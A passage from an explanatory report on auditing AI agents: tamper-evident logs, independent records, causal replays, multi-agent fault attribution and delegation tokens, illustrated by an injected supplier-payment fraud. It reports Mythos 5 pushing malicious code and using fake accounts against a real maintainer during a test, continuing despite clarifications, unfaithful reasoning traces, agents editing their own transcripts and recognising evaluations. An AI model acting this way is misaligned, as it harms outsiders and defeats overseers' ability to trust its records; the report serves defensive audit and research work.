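A signature is weak evidence that a record is unaltered if the company that could have altered it holds the signing key. If the purchasing company controls the agent's key, it can edit the payment record and sign it again. An outside copy of the earlier hash would expose the edit, even though the new signature would be valid.

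To create a trusted timestamp, an outside authority signs a record's hash together with the time. If the authority stamped the clerk's approval at 09:05, nobody could have invented the approval that afternoon, but the stamp would not show that the clerk approved at 09:01:25. A timestamp request takes about 50 to 200 milliseconds, so stamping records in batches is better, according to *Agent Audit Trail*, a proposed logging format (Sharif, 2026).

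Crosby and Wallach point out that the security of write-once devices depends on their working correctly. Who runs them also matters. Sharif suggests keeping one copy of the log in a searchable database and another in append-only storage controlled by someone else, such as a compliance team or an outside auditor, and comparing the two hourly or daily.

### Capturing records outside the agent's reach

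All of these techniques protect a record only after it has been written, and in most agent software the harness writes it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that the harness was the only writer in every one. The researchers also ran five harnesses on fourteen tasks and gave the records to a panel of people and to AI models from three vendors. These readers could say what had gone wrong in up to nine runs in ten. But the best reader noticed only half of the alterations the researchers had made, and the two readers that named the fault most often could not tell what a harness had left out. A transcript can therefore help diagnose a problem and still be unreliable as evidence in a dispute.

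The model doesn't normally write to the transcript, but an agent that can run commands on the machine where its transcript is stored may be able to edit the file, and so may an attacker who takes over the agent. The falsified tool-call records in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident show that this risk is real.

It is safer to record at a point the agent must pass through to act, such as a gateway between the agent and its tools. Sharif recommends that a separate component write the records and sign them with its own key, at least for agents whose identity an outside authority has certified. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) has the software the user sees, the agent and the outside services each record their own behaviour, and links the records with a shared identifier. It keeps the store separate from the agent because an agent's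 records of itself may help engineers but cannot settle a dispute with an outsider.

They also describe an alternative in which each agent keeps its own store and sends its records to the store of any agent it deals with. If a payments firm ran the second agent in the licence case, the firm and the purchasing company would each hold the other's records. Neither could later change its own copy unnoticed, but this would not help if the original entry was false.

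A gateway can record only what passes through it. If the second agent also had a company card number and could pay on a website, the gateway's log might be perfect and still omit a payment. The company therefore has to show that the agent had no other way to pay, which requires evidence about the agent's permissions and network access as well as the log.

The agent's own summary is weaker evidence than any of these records. In the licence case, the agent might have finished by writing "I renewed the licences and paid the supplier €18,400." It would have written this from a context containing the fraudulent email, so it would have repeated the mistake even without trying to hide it. Investigators should keep the summary because it shows what the manager was told, but check each statement against the tool calls and the bank's records.

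### Matching records from independent systems

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes an invented case in which a firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes verification. The log lists three external emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway recorded four from the agent's account.

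The gateway's record proves that there was a fourth email but not who sent it. The agent may have sent it by a route the log didn't cover, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao and colleagues therefore leave undecided whether the email broke the rule until another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the sending program, shows where it came from.

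They also prove that no amount of protection for the agent's log could have solved this. An agent that sends only approved emails can produce the same log as one that also sends an unapproved email and leaves it out. An auditor who has only the log can't distinguish the two cases, so no sound method can conclude that every email had approval. Signing the log or anchoring its hashes doesn't help, because the signatures and hashes would be identical too.

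Disproving the claim is easier than supporting it. One email that the agent definitely sent disproves it if a complete record of approvals contains no approval for that email. The proofs assume that the audited party may leave actions out but never invents them, and that the independent system records accurately, but both assumptions can fail in real systems.

In an experiment from *Hearsay*, cited by Zhao and colleagues, a hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none of the 28 omissions and fabrications that the researchers had planted. A log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

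In the licence case, investigators should check that each payment in the log appears on the bank statement with the same amount and account number, which would expose the edit from 4471 to 9920. They should also look for payments on the statement that are missing from the log. The statement would not show an attempt that the harness blocked before it reached the bank, or which email the agent had read.

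The second record also has to be independent of the first. Zhao and colleagues count a gateway run by a different team in the same firm as independent, which seems reasonable for an internal audit, but a regulator may want more because the same managers could put pressure on both teams. Sequence numbers can also help. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) numbers the entries in each channel so that a dropped entry leaves a visible gap, but this does not reveal actions that never passed through the channel.

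### A proposed format for agent audit trails

Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* combines many of these ideas in one format. The August 19, 2026 version has twelve required fields and a longer list of optional ones.

| Purpose | Fields |
|---|---|
| Identify the record (required) | Record identifier, time, session identifier |
| Identify the agent (required) | Agent identifier, software version, trust level from L0 (identity not verified) to L4 |
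| Describe the action (required) | Type, details, outcome |
| Fix the order (required) | Previous record's identifier, previous record's hash, whether the record was written before, during or after the action |
| Add evidence (optional) | Model used, hashes of input and output, signature, outside timestamp, component that wrote the record, reasons for a refusal, human override |

The trail's entry types include tool calls and their responses, decisions, delegation to another agent and escalation to a person. Possible outcomes include "denied" and "escalated", so the trail can contain attempts that never became actions.

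The field that marks a record as made before, during or after the action is important because a log entry written after a payment can include a claim that the software checked the company's rules first, but does not prove that it did. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, the proposal requires a record before any payment and normally another afterwards. Software that wrote its records late could still label them "before", so verifying the label also requires an outside timestamp or a separate recorder.

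For the licence payment, the format would show the hand-off to the second agent and whether the payment tool reported success. If the software treated the clerk's approval as an escalation, an optional field could hold a hash of what the clerk received. Investigators could use the hash to confirm that a saved copy of the approval screen was genuine, but not to recreate the screen.

The format is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, and nobody has adopted it as a standard. The IETF's website lists it as an individual submission, and such drafts expire after six months unless somebody updates them. Its "Standards Track" label only describes what its author intends. The draft also changes quickly, and had reached revision 11 by November 2026. According to Shaw, that revision added signed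 statements of completeness.

Several competing drafts cover similar topics. In May 2026, Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* requested an IETF session to set up a working group on auditing agents. Shaw reported in November that the IETF had not yet formed the group. If a supplier advertises logs that "comply" with one of these drafts, a buyer should ask which revision the supplier means.

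### Privacy limits on what a company can keep

The most useful record for an investigator is the full text that the model read. In the licence case, that could include names, bank details and unrelated emails that the mailbox search returned. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. People can also ask a company to erase their data. The company can refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim or has a legal duty to keep it, and the EU AI Act sets minimum retention periods for some logs. But a company can't keep every prompt forever just in case one matters later.

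One option is redaction, masking personal data and secrets before storage. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's guidance on AI incidents suggests it when full prompts are too sensitive to keep. Investigators can still follow the conversation, but a filter that masks bank details would remove both the supplier's old account number and the fraudster's new one. Nobody could then tell from the log whether the model was given the correct number. Redaction is also irreversible unless the original exists elsewhere.

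The centre also suggests storing a hash of the prompt with details such as the time, user and model. Sharif's format goes further and bans raw inputs and outputs from the audit trail. It stores even the arguments of a tool call as a hash. Investigators could tell from the trail alone that the second agent made a payment call, but not which account it paid.

A hash is still useful if the original turns up somewhere else. If the mailbox still holds the fraudulent email, investigators can hash it and compare the result with the hash in the trail. They need an exact copy in the same layout, because a single changed character would make the comparison fail. Hashing short, predictable data may not make it anonymous, because somebody with a list of the account numbers of the company's suppliers could hash each one and see which matches.

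The third option is to keep the full content in separate encrypted storage and put only its hash in the audit trail. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts content by default and lets the company disclose one event at a time, so an auditor could read the licence payment without opening the rest of the mailbox. *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted content after the retention period and records the erasure in the chain. The chain's hashes cover a fingerprint of the content rather than the encrypted data, so the chain can still be verified afterwards. This option preserves the most evidence while the content exists, but investigators need permission to decrypt it, and losing the key has the same effect as deleting the evidence.

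Sharif's format replaces a deleted record with a "tombstone" that keeps the record's identifier, time, place in the chain and hash, and adds the reason for deletion. Without the stored hash, the chain would appear broken at the next record. But a dishonest company could replace an embarrassing payment record with a tombstone citing an erasure request, and the chain would still verify. An auditor who finds such a tombstone should ask to see the request.

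Companies can also keep hashes for years after deleting the content, as Sardianos and colleagues suggest, because hashes take up little space. The hashes are only useful if another copy of the content survives. If the purchasing company deletes its transcripts after 30 days and discovers the fraud after six weeks, it could use the hashes to confirm that the email in the mailbox was the one the agent read, but not to recover what else was in the context when the model chose the account. To preserve that, the company would have to keep the full content long enough for somebody to notice the fraud, and suspend deletion for the affected runs as soon as anyone questions a payment.

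## Establishing why the agent did it

Even with complete and unaltered records, the purchasing company could prove only that the second agent read an email with new bank details and then paid €18,400 into the account given there. The company's auditor, its insurer and the supplier would still ask why the agent did so, and they might mean different things by the question.

| Meaning of "why" | Possible answer in the licence case | Evidence needed |
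|---|---|---|
| The reason the model stated | The supplier had changed banks | Reasoning trace, final message |
| The input that made the difference | The email, or the absence of the old bank details | Many reruns with that input changed |
| The fault in design or training | The harness dropped the old details, or training left the model too trusting of emails | Code, settings, tests of other models, training records |

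These answers can all be correct at once, but they require different repairs. The company can change a harness that drops bank details, but only the provider can retrain a model that relies too readily on emails.

### What a reasoning trace is worth as evidence

Suppose the second agent's reasoning trace includes the sentence "The supplier has moved to a new bank, so I will use the new account." To treat this as the real reason, an investigator has to assume that the trace is complete, that it mentions everything that mattered, and that the reasoning led to the action instead of justifying a choice the model was going to make anyway.

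Some providers return only a summary of the reasoning trace, as OpenAI does in Codex, and a summary can omit the sentence an investigator needs. Researchers who study reasoning closely try to avoid summaries. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) analysed several models for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. For each of two Anthropic models, they counted what the model did in 500 runs with summarised reasoning, and studied how it reasoned in another 100 runs with the full text.

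A complete trace can still omit what influenced the model. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

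AISI's 2026 measurements show that traces from newer models also leave out important considerations. Järviniemi and colleagues studied runs in which models attacked a software developer unconnected to their task. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of these runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In separate simulated tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 raised the possibility in 2% of runs that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the test was for, 45% of its answers identified that purpose, though the question itself may have prompted some of them. In neither case did the researchers first establish that the missing consideration had influenced the model, so these percentages are not comparable with those from 2025.

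A trace is therefore better evidence of what a model considered than of what it ignored. If the second agent's trace quotes the fraudster's account number, the model had that number when it wrote the trace. If the trace contains a plan to get around the clerk, investigators have a strong lead. But if it contains no such plan, or offers an innocent explanation, they need other evidence. HANSARD, a design by Sardianos and colleagues for recording and investigating groups of agents, goes further. It stores an agent's account of its own reasoning but doesn't treat it as evidence of cause.

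Investigators would still lose a lot by ignoring reasoning traces. Järviniemi and colleagues had no clear way to verify the models' reasoning, but they found it crucial to understanding the incident at all.

### Why the same input can lead to a different action

An investigator can check a stated reason by running the agent again without the supposed cause, but cannot assume that any difference comes from that change. Gruber and Hilgert found that the same request to OpenClaw can leave different traces.

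Part of the variation is deliberate. A model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. That token becomes part of the input for the next one, so one different word early in the reasoning can lead to a different tool call.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always choose the most probable token, but this doesn't guarantee that a rerun will give the same result. Servers often process several customers' requests together, and the grouping can change the order in which the chips add numbers. Because computers round their results, a different order can produce a slightly different total, which can change the token chosen when two are almost equally probable. The agent's surroundings may also have changed, for example if new emails have arrived or the provider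 has updated the model.

Small variations add up over a long run. If an agent has a 98% chance of repeating its original action at each of 50 steps, the chance that it repeats all 50 is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. So a single rerun that pays the right supplier would not show that the original transcript was false or that somebody had fixed the problem.

### Replaying the licence payment

Investigators can deal with this by running the same situation many times and comparing rates:

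1. They choose a moment just before the action and restore the context, model version, settings and tools from that moment.
2. They replace the real tools with recorded or simulated ones, so that no rerun moves money.
3. They run the agent many times without changing anything, to find out how often it repeats the action.
4. They change one input and run it the same number of times.
5. They compare the two rates, allowing for chance.

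In the licence case, investigators might restart the second agent just after its mailbox search. The counts below are invented.

| What the model reads | Payments to the fraudster in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| The original context | 71 |
| An ordinary supplier email in place of the fraudulent one | 0 |
| The fraudulent email without its hidden instructions | 68 |
| The original context plus the supplier's old bank details | 12 |

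The drop from 71 to 0 was almost certain in advance, because the agent could hardly pay an account number it had never read. It confirms where the number came from. The other two comparisons are better evidence of the cause. Removing the hidden instructions reduced the payments by 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 16-point reduction to a 10-point increase, so the instructions may have had no effect. Restoring the old bank details reduced the payments by 59 points, with an interval of roughly 48 to 70.

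The company should therefore look first at why the old details were missing. It could also estimate how often their absence was decisive. If p₁ is the payment rate without the old details and p₀ the rate with them, the share of fraudulent payments that the details would have prevented is:

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = (0.71 − 0.12) / 0.71 ≈ 83%

This assumes that the old details never make the agent more likely to pay the fraudster. Even if that is true, the result for the real payment is still a probability, because nobody can rerun that morning to see what would have happened.

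The result of a replay also depends on what investigators substitute for the item they remove. Deleting the email would leave an empty search result, which could change the agent's behaviour, so replacing it with an ordinary email is a fairer comparison. Recorded tool results are enough only while the agent repeats its original steps. If the agent looks up the supplier during a rerun in a database it did not open during the incident, someone has to supply a realistic answer.

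Sardianos and colleagues propose saving what a replay needs in a "determinism capsule", which contains the randomness settings, a fingerprint of the model version and every tool response. A company that uses a model through a provider's service may be unable to restore the exact version. In that case, Sardianos and colleagues recommend that investigators make no causal claim, which seems right if the behaviour depends heavily on the version. If several versions produced the behaviour at similar rates, though, I would expect an auditor to give the result some weight.

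### The UK AI Security Institute's replays

AISI used this method on a real incident from July 2026, separate from the Hugging Face intrusion of the same month. In a hacking exercise, it had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI (2026) reports that it caused no real-world harm.

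In the transcript, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", which suggests it may have thought they were part of the exercise. In August, AISI was still unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). If the agent attacked because it thought the maintainer was simulated, evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped it.

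Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by restarting the run from a shortened version of its context, made just before the model submitted the code. They first removed misleading words such as "persona", then added between 0 and 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, for 225 runs per model. A simulator without internet access answered the tool calls, and another AI model classified the results. Separately, the researchers asked each model about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

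With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but its behaviour did not change. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs, counting runs where it only prepared or attempted one, which suggests a true rate of at least about 89%. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in 3 of 25 runs (95% interval roughly 3% to 31%).

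The model's stated reason therefore explains its behaviour poorly. Evidence against that reason changed the model's answers but not its actions, while an explicit ban prevented most attacks. The researchers suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. They identified 15 types of invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting the view that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 sometimes treated a date in 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. It also used invalid arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability is unlikely to explain them.

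Other models besides Mythos 5 also showed a mismatch between their answers and actions, but the number that did depended on the question. When the researchers asked whether an attack would harm a real person, six of seven models often attacked after answering yes in the same situation. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear mismatch. An investigator who interviews a model after an incident should therefore try several wordings and keep all the answers.

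The replays provide less evidence about the underlying fault. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have rewarded reasoning that helped complete tasks, whether or not it was sound, but they had no access to the training process. For the test, AISI had also allowed internet access and turned off safeguards against hacking, and it acknowledged that its choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

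To find out whether the problem was wider, the researchers tested eight models on 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six in 8% or fewer. Anthropic's newer models did so in 1% of runs or fewer, but they suspected far more often that they were in an alignment evaluation. They may have been better trained, or may have behaved well because they recognised the test.

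GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and the researchers left it out of their main analysis of the incident for a similar reason. This is a problem for replays in general, because a purchasing agent that recognises a simulated bank may behave differently than it would when moving real money.

Bot Mutiny reported that Anthropic did its own study of the incident and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about whether training or awareness of the test explains the newer models' better behaviour, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The two teams shared transcripts and discussed their findings, so their agreement is not fully independent. AISI is also giving the transcripts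 to METR, an outside evaluator, for a separate review.

### When either of two agents would have been enough

Replays that remove one thing at a time rely on but-for causation, which counts an event as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. This works for the original licence case, where removing either the fraudulent email or the clerk's approval would have prevented the payment to the fraudster. An outcome can have several but-for causes, and the test doesn't rank them.

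The but-for test fails when a backup would have caused the same harm. Suppose two of a company's payment agents, A and B, both read the fraudulent email. A pays first, and a check against duplicate payments stops B. If investigators remove A from the replay, B pays the fraudster instead, and if they remove B, A still pays. Neither agent is therefore a but-for cause of the payment, even though A sent the money.

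Someone can exploit this weakness deliberately by spreading a harmful act across interchangeable agents so that no single one appears to have caused it, which Sardianos and colleagues call "attribution laundering". The same pattern can arise innocently, because companies often run duplicate agents for reliability.

### Graded attribution in HANSARD

HANSARD first measures how much the probability of harm falls when investigators remove an agent or a group of agents from the replay:

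v(X) = P(harm) − P(harm without X)

When A and B back each other up, removing either one alone does not prevent the payment, so v(A) and v(B) are both 0. Removing both does prevent it, so v(A and B) is 1. To identify which agent acted, investigators remove A and hold B to what it did on the day, which was not to pay. Nobody pays, so A counts as a cause. HANSARD also reports how many other agents investigators had to hold in place, in this case one. A finding of no cause has to state how many combinations the search covered, and it does not clear anyone.

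A further measure, the synergy residual, shows whether the harm came from the combination of agents:

ρ = [v(all agents) − sum of v for each agent alone] / v(all agents)

The table compares the backup case with a chain in which A has to hand the payment to B, so removing either A or B stops the payment.

| Measure | Either agent would have paid | Both agents were needed |
|---|---|---|
| v(A) | 0 | 1 |
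| v(B) | 0 | 1 |
| v(A and B) | 1 | 1 |
| Synergy residual ρ | 1 | −1 |
| Share of responsibility for each agent | ½ | ½ |

The shares in the last row are Shapley values, which come from game theory and average an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could be removed. They are the same in both cases, so they mean little without ρ. In the backup case, they also give B half the responsibility for a payment it never made. HANSARD reports causes separately from responsibility, and a reader who looked only at the shares would miss that A acted alone.

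HANSARD limits what investigators may claim according to their evidence:

| Level | Evidence | Strongest permitted claim |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A plausible story based on the transcript | A hypothesis |
| E1 | A sealed record with proof of integrity and completeness | A description of what the system recorded |
| E2 | E1 plus replays with stated uncertainty | A cause |
| E3 | E2 plus independent records from separate organisations | A named person or organisation behind the agent |

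Preparations made before an incident determine the highest level the findings can reach. If the purchasing company had only ordinary application logs, its findings would stay at E0 however carefully it investigated. To reach E3, it would also have needed a standing agreement with other organisations to preserve and share evidence. This rule is strict, since a bank statement obtained after the fraud is still independent evidence of where the money went, even if nobody arranged for it in advance.

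Nobody has shown that HANSARD works in practice. Sardianos and colleagues describe it as an architecture rather than a system and report no experiments. They don't yet know what value of ρ should cause concern, or how it behaves when some agents are interchangeable and others are not. The replays could also take a lot of computation. Calculating exact Shapley values for ten agents means testing 1,023 groups, which at 100 replays each comes to more than 100,000 runs. The paper also cites a study with human participants in which no formal measure of responsibility consistently matched people's judgements.

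### Automated fault attribution

Investigators can save work by giving the transcripts to an AI model and asking which agent was at fault. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark that tests how well this works on failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. People had marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step where the decisive error occurred. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for identifying the step was right 14.2% of the time. The benchmark defines the decisive error as the earliest one whose correction would have turned failure into success. This is a but-for test, so it has the same difficulty with backups.

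Better records may help more than a better reader of those records. Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Canary-Mas*, built 975 pairs of tasks in finance, healthcare and three other fields. The tasks in each pair were identical except that in one, a participant misused something it was normally allowed to send, such as a description of its own abilities or a message claiming an approval it had no power to give. The researchers had planted the misuse, so they knew which agent was responsible.

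They compared two kinds of evidence for finding that agent. Ordinary communication protocol logs recorded the exchanges between agents. Linked records also connected each message to the agent that received it, the decision that relied on it and the change that followed. The F1 score for attribution rose from 29.7% with the ordinary logs to 95.5% with the linked records. F1 combines the share of accusations that are correct with the share of culprits found, so it can't be compared directly with the accuracy figures from Who&When.

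The links also matter because a successful deception doesn't always lead to harm. In one of the paper's examples, a coordinating agent chooses the wrong payment service because of a misleading description. The next agent may accept the service's answer and prepare the payment, or it may check the approval and hold the payment. Across the tests, the share of successful deceptions that led to harm ranged from 7.1% to 100%. An investigator who has found the misleading message therefore still has to show that a later agent relied on it.

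The 95.5% score comes from favourable conditions. Each task had one planted culprit, and the researchers assumed that the recording system was trustworthy and that no agents colluded to deceive. In the licence case, linked records could show that the second agent took the account number from the email and used it in the payment. If a compromised harness had written those records, or if two agents had each been ready to pay, the score would be a poor guide to how reliable the result was.

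## Tracing an action to a request and an authorising person

Replays might show that the fraudulent email and the missing bank details caused the €18,400 payment. The purchasing company would still have to show whose request the agents were carrying out and whose authority covered the payment. A log often lists only one username, which may not identify either person.

### Five roles behind one payment

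To separate the roles in the licence case, suppose that the finance director gave the manager a purchasing budget and that the head of procurement set up both agents.

| Role | What this person or body does | In the licence case | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requester | Asks for the work | The manager | The original message |
| Authorising person | Grants the authority that covers the action | The finance director, through the manager's budget | The company's record of spending powers |
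| Approver | Says yes to one particular action | The clerk | The approval record |
| Owner of the agent | Decides what the agent may do and which systems it can reach | The head of procurement | The company's register of agents |
| Party answerable in law | Bears the legal consequences | Probably the purchasing company | Contracts, statutes, court decisions |

A sole trader with one agent may fill all five roles. In a larger company, the roles can easily fall to different people, and each person's authority may cover only part of what happened. If the clerk could release payments but only another team could change a supplier's bank details, then the manager authorised a renewal and the clerk approved a payment, but nobody authorised the new account.

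A commentator quoted in Enterprise Security Tech's report on guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners wants every agent to have a human owner who signs off on the systems it can access and the risks it can take. The role exists so that somebody has agreed to the agent's permissions before anything goes wrong, but the owner may know nothing about a particular payment.

The law may hold a company to a transaction that nobody inside it authorised. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes the doctrine of apparent authority, under which a company can be responsible for an act that a reasonable outsider would think its agent had permission to perform. If the purchasing agent had ordered twice as many licences as the manager wanted, the real supplier might be able to insist on payment. It is uncertain how courts will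 apply this doctrine to AI agents, but Air Canada has already lost a case in which it argued that it was not liable for information its online chatbot had given.

*An agent's account of what it did is not a record* (Neely, 2026) reports that an Australian parliamentary committee recommended in November 2026 that the law be able to hold people or companies accountable for tasks they hand to agents. Neely expects the first question in any disputed deal to be "show me the mandate".

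### What the use of a credential proves

A company may answer that question by pointing to a credential, meaning the password, key or token by which a system recognises a user. The argument is that the user's credential was used, so the user authorised the action. Suppose the bank's log lists the manager's login next to the €18,400 payment. The manager might have:

- made the payment by hand
- told the agent to pay this particular account
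- told the agent to renew the licences and left the account number to it
- given the agent the login months earlier for a different task
- left the login in a settings file, where somebody stole it.

The log entry would be the same in each case, but only in the first two did the manager choose the account.

*Back to the Future*, a post by two identity specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that people routinely give agents their own credentials. Many keys and tokens work for anyone who holds them, and they often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs. An agent that runs under a user's account can also act without the user's full understanding or consent. This undermines non-repudiation, the property that people cannot credibly deny their own actions. According to Enterprise Security Tech, guidance from CISA and its partners describes a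 similar danger, in which a compromised agent with excessive permissions approves payments and still looks legitimate in the audit logs.

Access is also different from authority. The bank can check that the manager's login is able to make payments, but it probably doesn't know that the company forbids payments to new accounts without a phone call to the supplier.

The credential is still useful evidence because it limits the search to the people and programs that could have used it. If the login required a physical key that the manager carried and the agent could not use, the argument would be much stronger. If the company stored the password in the agent's settings, the log entry would prove little about the manager.

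### Four ways an action can begin

Investigators therefore have to go back to the request itself. Gruber and Hilgert suggest working backwards from each important tool call. The reasoning trace may refer to a user's message, a memory note, a scheduled trigger or the model's own earlier reasoning. Some channels help to identify the requester. When a message reaches OpenClaw through Telegram, for example, the transcript can include the sender's name, user number and the time. Investigators can then place the action in one of four classes:

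| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directly instructed | A person asked for this action | The manager writes "Pay €18,400 to account 9920" |
| Derived from an ambiguous instruction | The agent chose the action to fulfil a broader request | The manager writes "Renew the licences", and the agent chooses a three-year plan |
| Started by the agent | No request led to the action | The agent cancels another subscription that it considers wasteful |
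| Indeterminate | The records do not settle the question | The transcript is missing |

Gruber and Hilgert describe these classes as a spectrum and give no detailed rules for borderline cases. Investigators would need such rules in four common situations.

A scheduled job runs without a new request. In OpenClaw, it may run in the user's main conversation or in a separate session, so an investigator who reads only the main conversation can miss it. Gruber and Hilgert treat scheduled actions without a preceding user message as a sign of autonomy. This is a reasonable way to find such actions, but it doesn't reliably show whether a person instructed them. If the manager had told the agent in January to renew the licences every March, the March payment would be directly instructed. If the agent had scheduled the renewal itself after noticing an expiry date, the payment would be its own initiative.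 Investigators need the record of who created the job, which may be much older than the payment.

A sub-agent's task can look like a person's request in OpenClaw's records, but the first agent's transcript also contains the task as that agent wrote it, so investigators can compare it with what the person originally wrote. If the purchasing agent added "use the most recent bank details in the mailbox" to the manager's request, the payment would be derived from the manager's instruction, even though the second agent did exactly what it was told.

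An instruction hidden in a document fits none of the classes well, because somebody did ask for the action but had no right to instruct the agent. Calling the action "started by the agent" would hide the attacker, and calling it "indeterminate" would be wrong if investigators had found the hidden instruction. Classifying each part of the action separately works better. In the licence case, the manager asked for the renewal, the agent decided to search the mailbox, and an outsider supplied the account number.

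A standing permission can authorise an action that nobody requested. Suppose the manager ticked "always allow renewals under €20,000" in March, and the agent renewed a little-used product in September without being asked. The agent started the action, but it may have had authority to do so. Conversely, if the manager had told the agent to pay €30,000 against a €20,000 limit, the payment would be directly instructed but unauthorised. Investigators should therefore record separately how an action began and whether anyone had authority for it.

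An old permission also needs checking when the agent acts on it, because the manager may have left the company or the budget may already be spent. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol in which software checks the company's current record of who may do what each time an agent relies on its authority. The same record governs human employees. The software then reserves the amount against both the limit for one transaction and the total limit, and issues a credential that works only once. The record includes its earlier versions, so an auditor could look up the rules that applied in September.

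### How a delegation chain works

These questions are much easier to answer if a company records each grant of authority as it happens. Companies usually start with OAuth, a widely used standard that lets one program act on a user's account in another without receiving the password. The program instead gets a token, a piece of data that grants certain rights, usually for a limited time.

*RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, extends the standard to programs that call other programs for a user. It distinguishes impersonation from delegation. With impersonation, the agent receives a token that identifies only the manager, so the payment tool cannot distinguish the agent from the manager. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token names both the person it acts for (the subject) and the agent itself (the actor).

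In the licence case, a delegation chain could work like this:

1. The head of procurement registers each agent under its own identity, with its own credentials.
2. The manager logs in and asks for the renewal. The company's authorisation server, the program that issues tokens, creates a token with the manager as subject.
3. The purchasing agent sends the server the manager's token together with its own. The server checks both and issues a new token for calling the second agent, with the manager as subject and the purchasing agent as actor.
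4. The second agent exchanges that token for another one before it calls the payment tool. The new token lists the second agent as the current actor and the purchasing agent as an earlier one.
5. The payment tool checks that the token is genuine, still valid and sufficient for the payment, and stores the token's details with the payment record.

Each exchange is a chance to reduce what the next agent can do. The limits and times below are invented.

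| Token used to call | Subject | Actor | What it permits | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The purchasing agent | Manager | None | Any purchase within the manager's budget | 8 hours |
| The second agent | Manager | Purchasing agent | Licence renewals up to €20,000 | 10 minutes |
| The payment tool | Manager | Second agent, after the purchasing agent | One payment up to €20,000 | 1 minute |

With these details in the payment record, investigators could trace the payment to the manager without relying on either agent's transcript. They would still need separate evidence for the clerk, whose approval is a different event, and the finance director, whose grant to the manager happened long before, because the tokens include neither. A token may also need more than one subject, for example if the purchasing agent combined three managers' renewals into one payment. *Identity Management for Agentic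 AI* (2025) includes agents that act for several users among its examples.

A shared service account would break the chain at the payment tool. Companies often create such accounts so that several programs can use one system. If every agent paid through a login called "purchasing-service", the payment record would not identify the manager or the second agent. Investigators could try to match the payment to a transcript by its reference or time, but anyone with the account's password could have produced the same record. The exchanges earlier in the chain would be of little help, because the payment system never received their result.

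A complete chain would not have prevented the fraud either. The last token permits one payment of up to €20,000 to any account, so the payment tool would accept the fraudster's account number. The company could instead restrict the token to accounts in its supplier database. Ordinary OAuth permissions are often too coarse for this, but NIST points to an extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that allows more detailed permissions.

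When such a limit is enforced outside the model, it applies regardless of what the model concludes. Neely describes a demonstration of this with AI Passport, a product from the software company ServiceNow, in which an agent had permission to refund amounts under $25. An $18 refund went through and a $40 request did not. If the limit had been written only in the agent's instructions, it would have depended on the model following them.

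Payment companies are also working on signed mandates, which tie a person's permission to the contents of a transaction. *Provable Authority* notes that Google's Agent Payments Protocol does this with a hash. If the manager had signed a mandate that included account 9920, a payment to account 4471 would not match it. However, if the agent had prepared the mandate after reading the fraudulent email and the clerk had signed it, the mandate would be valid but contain the wrong account.

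### Gaps in the token standard

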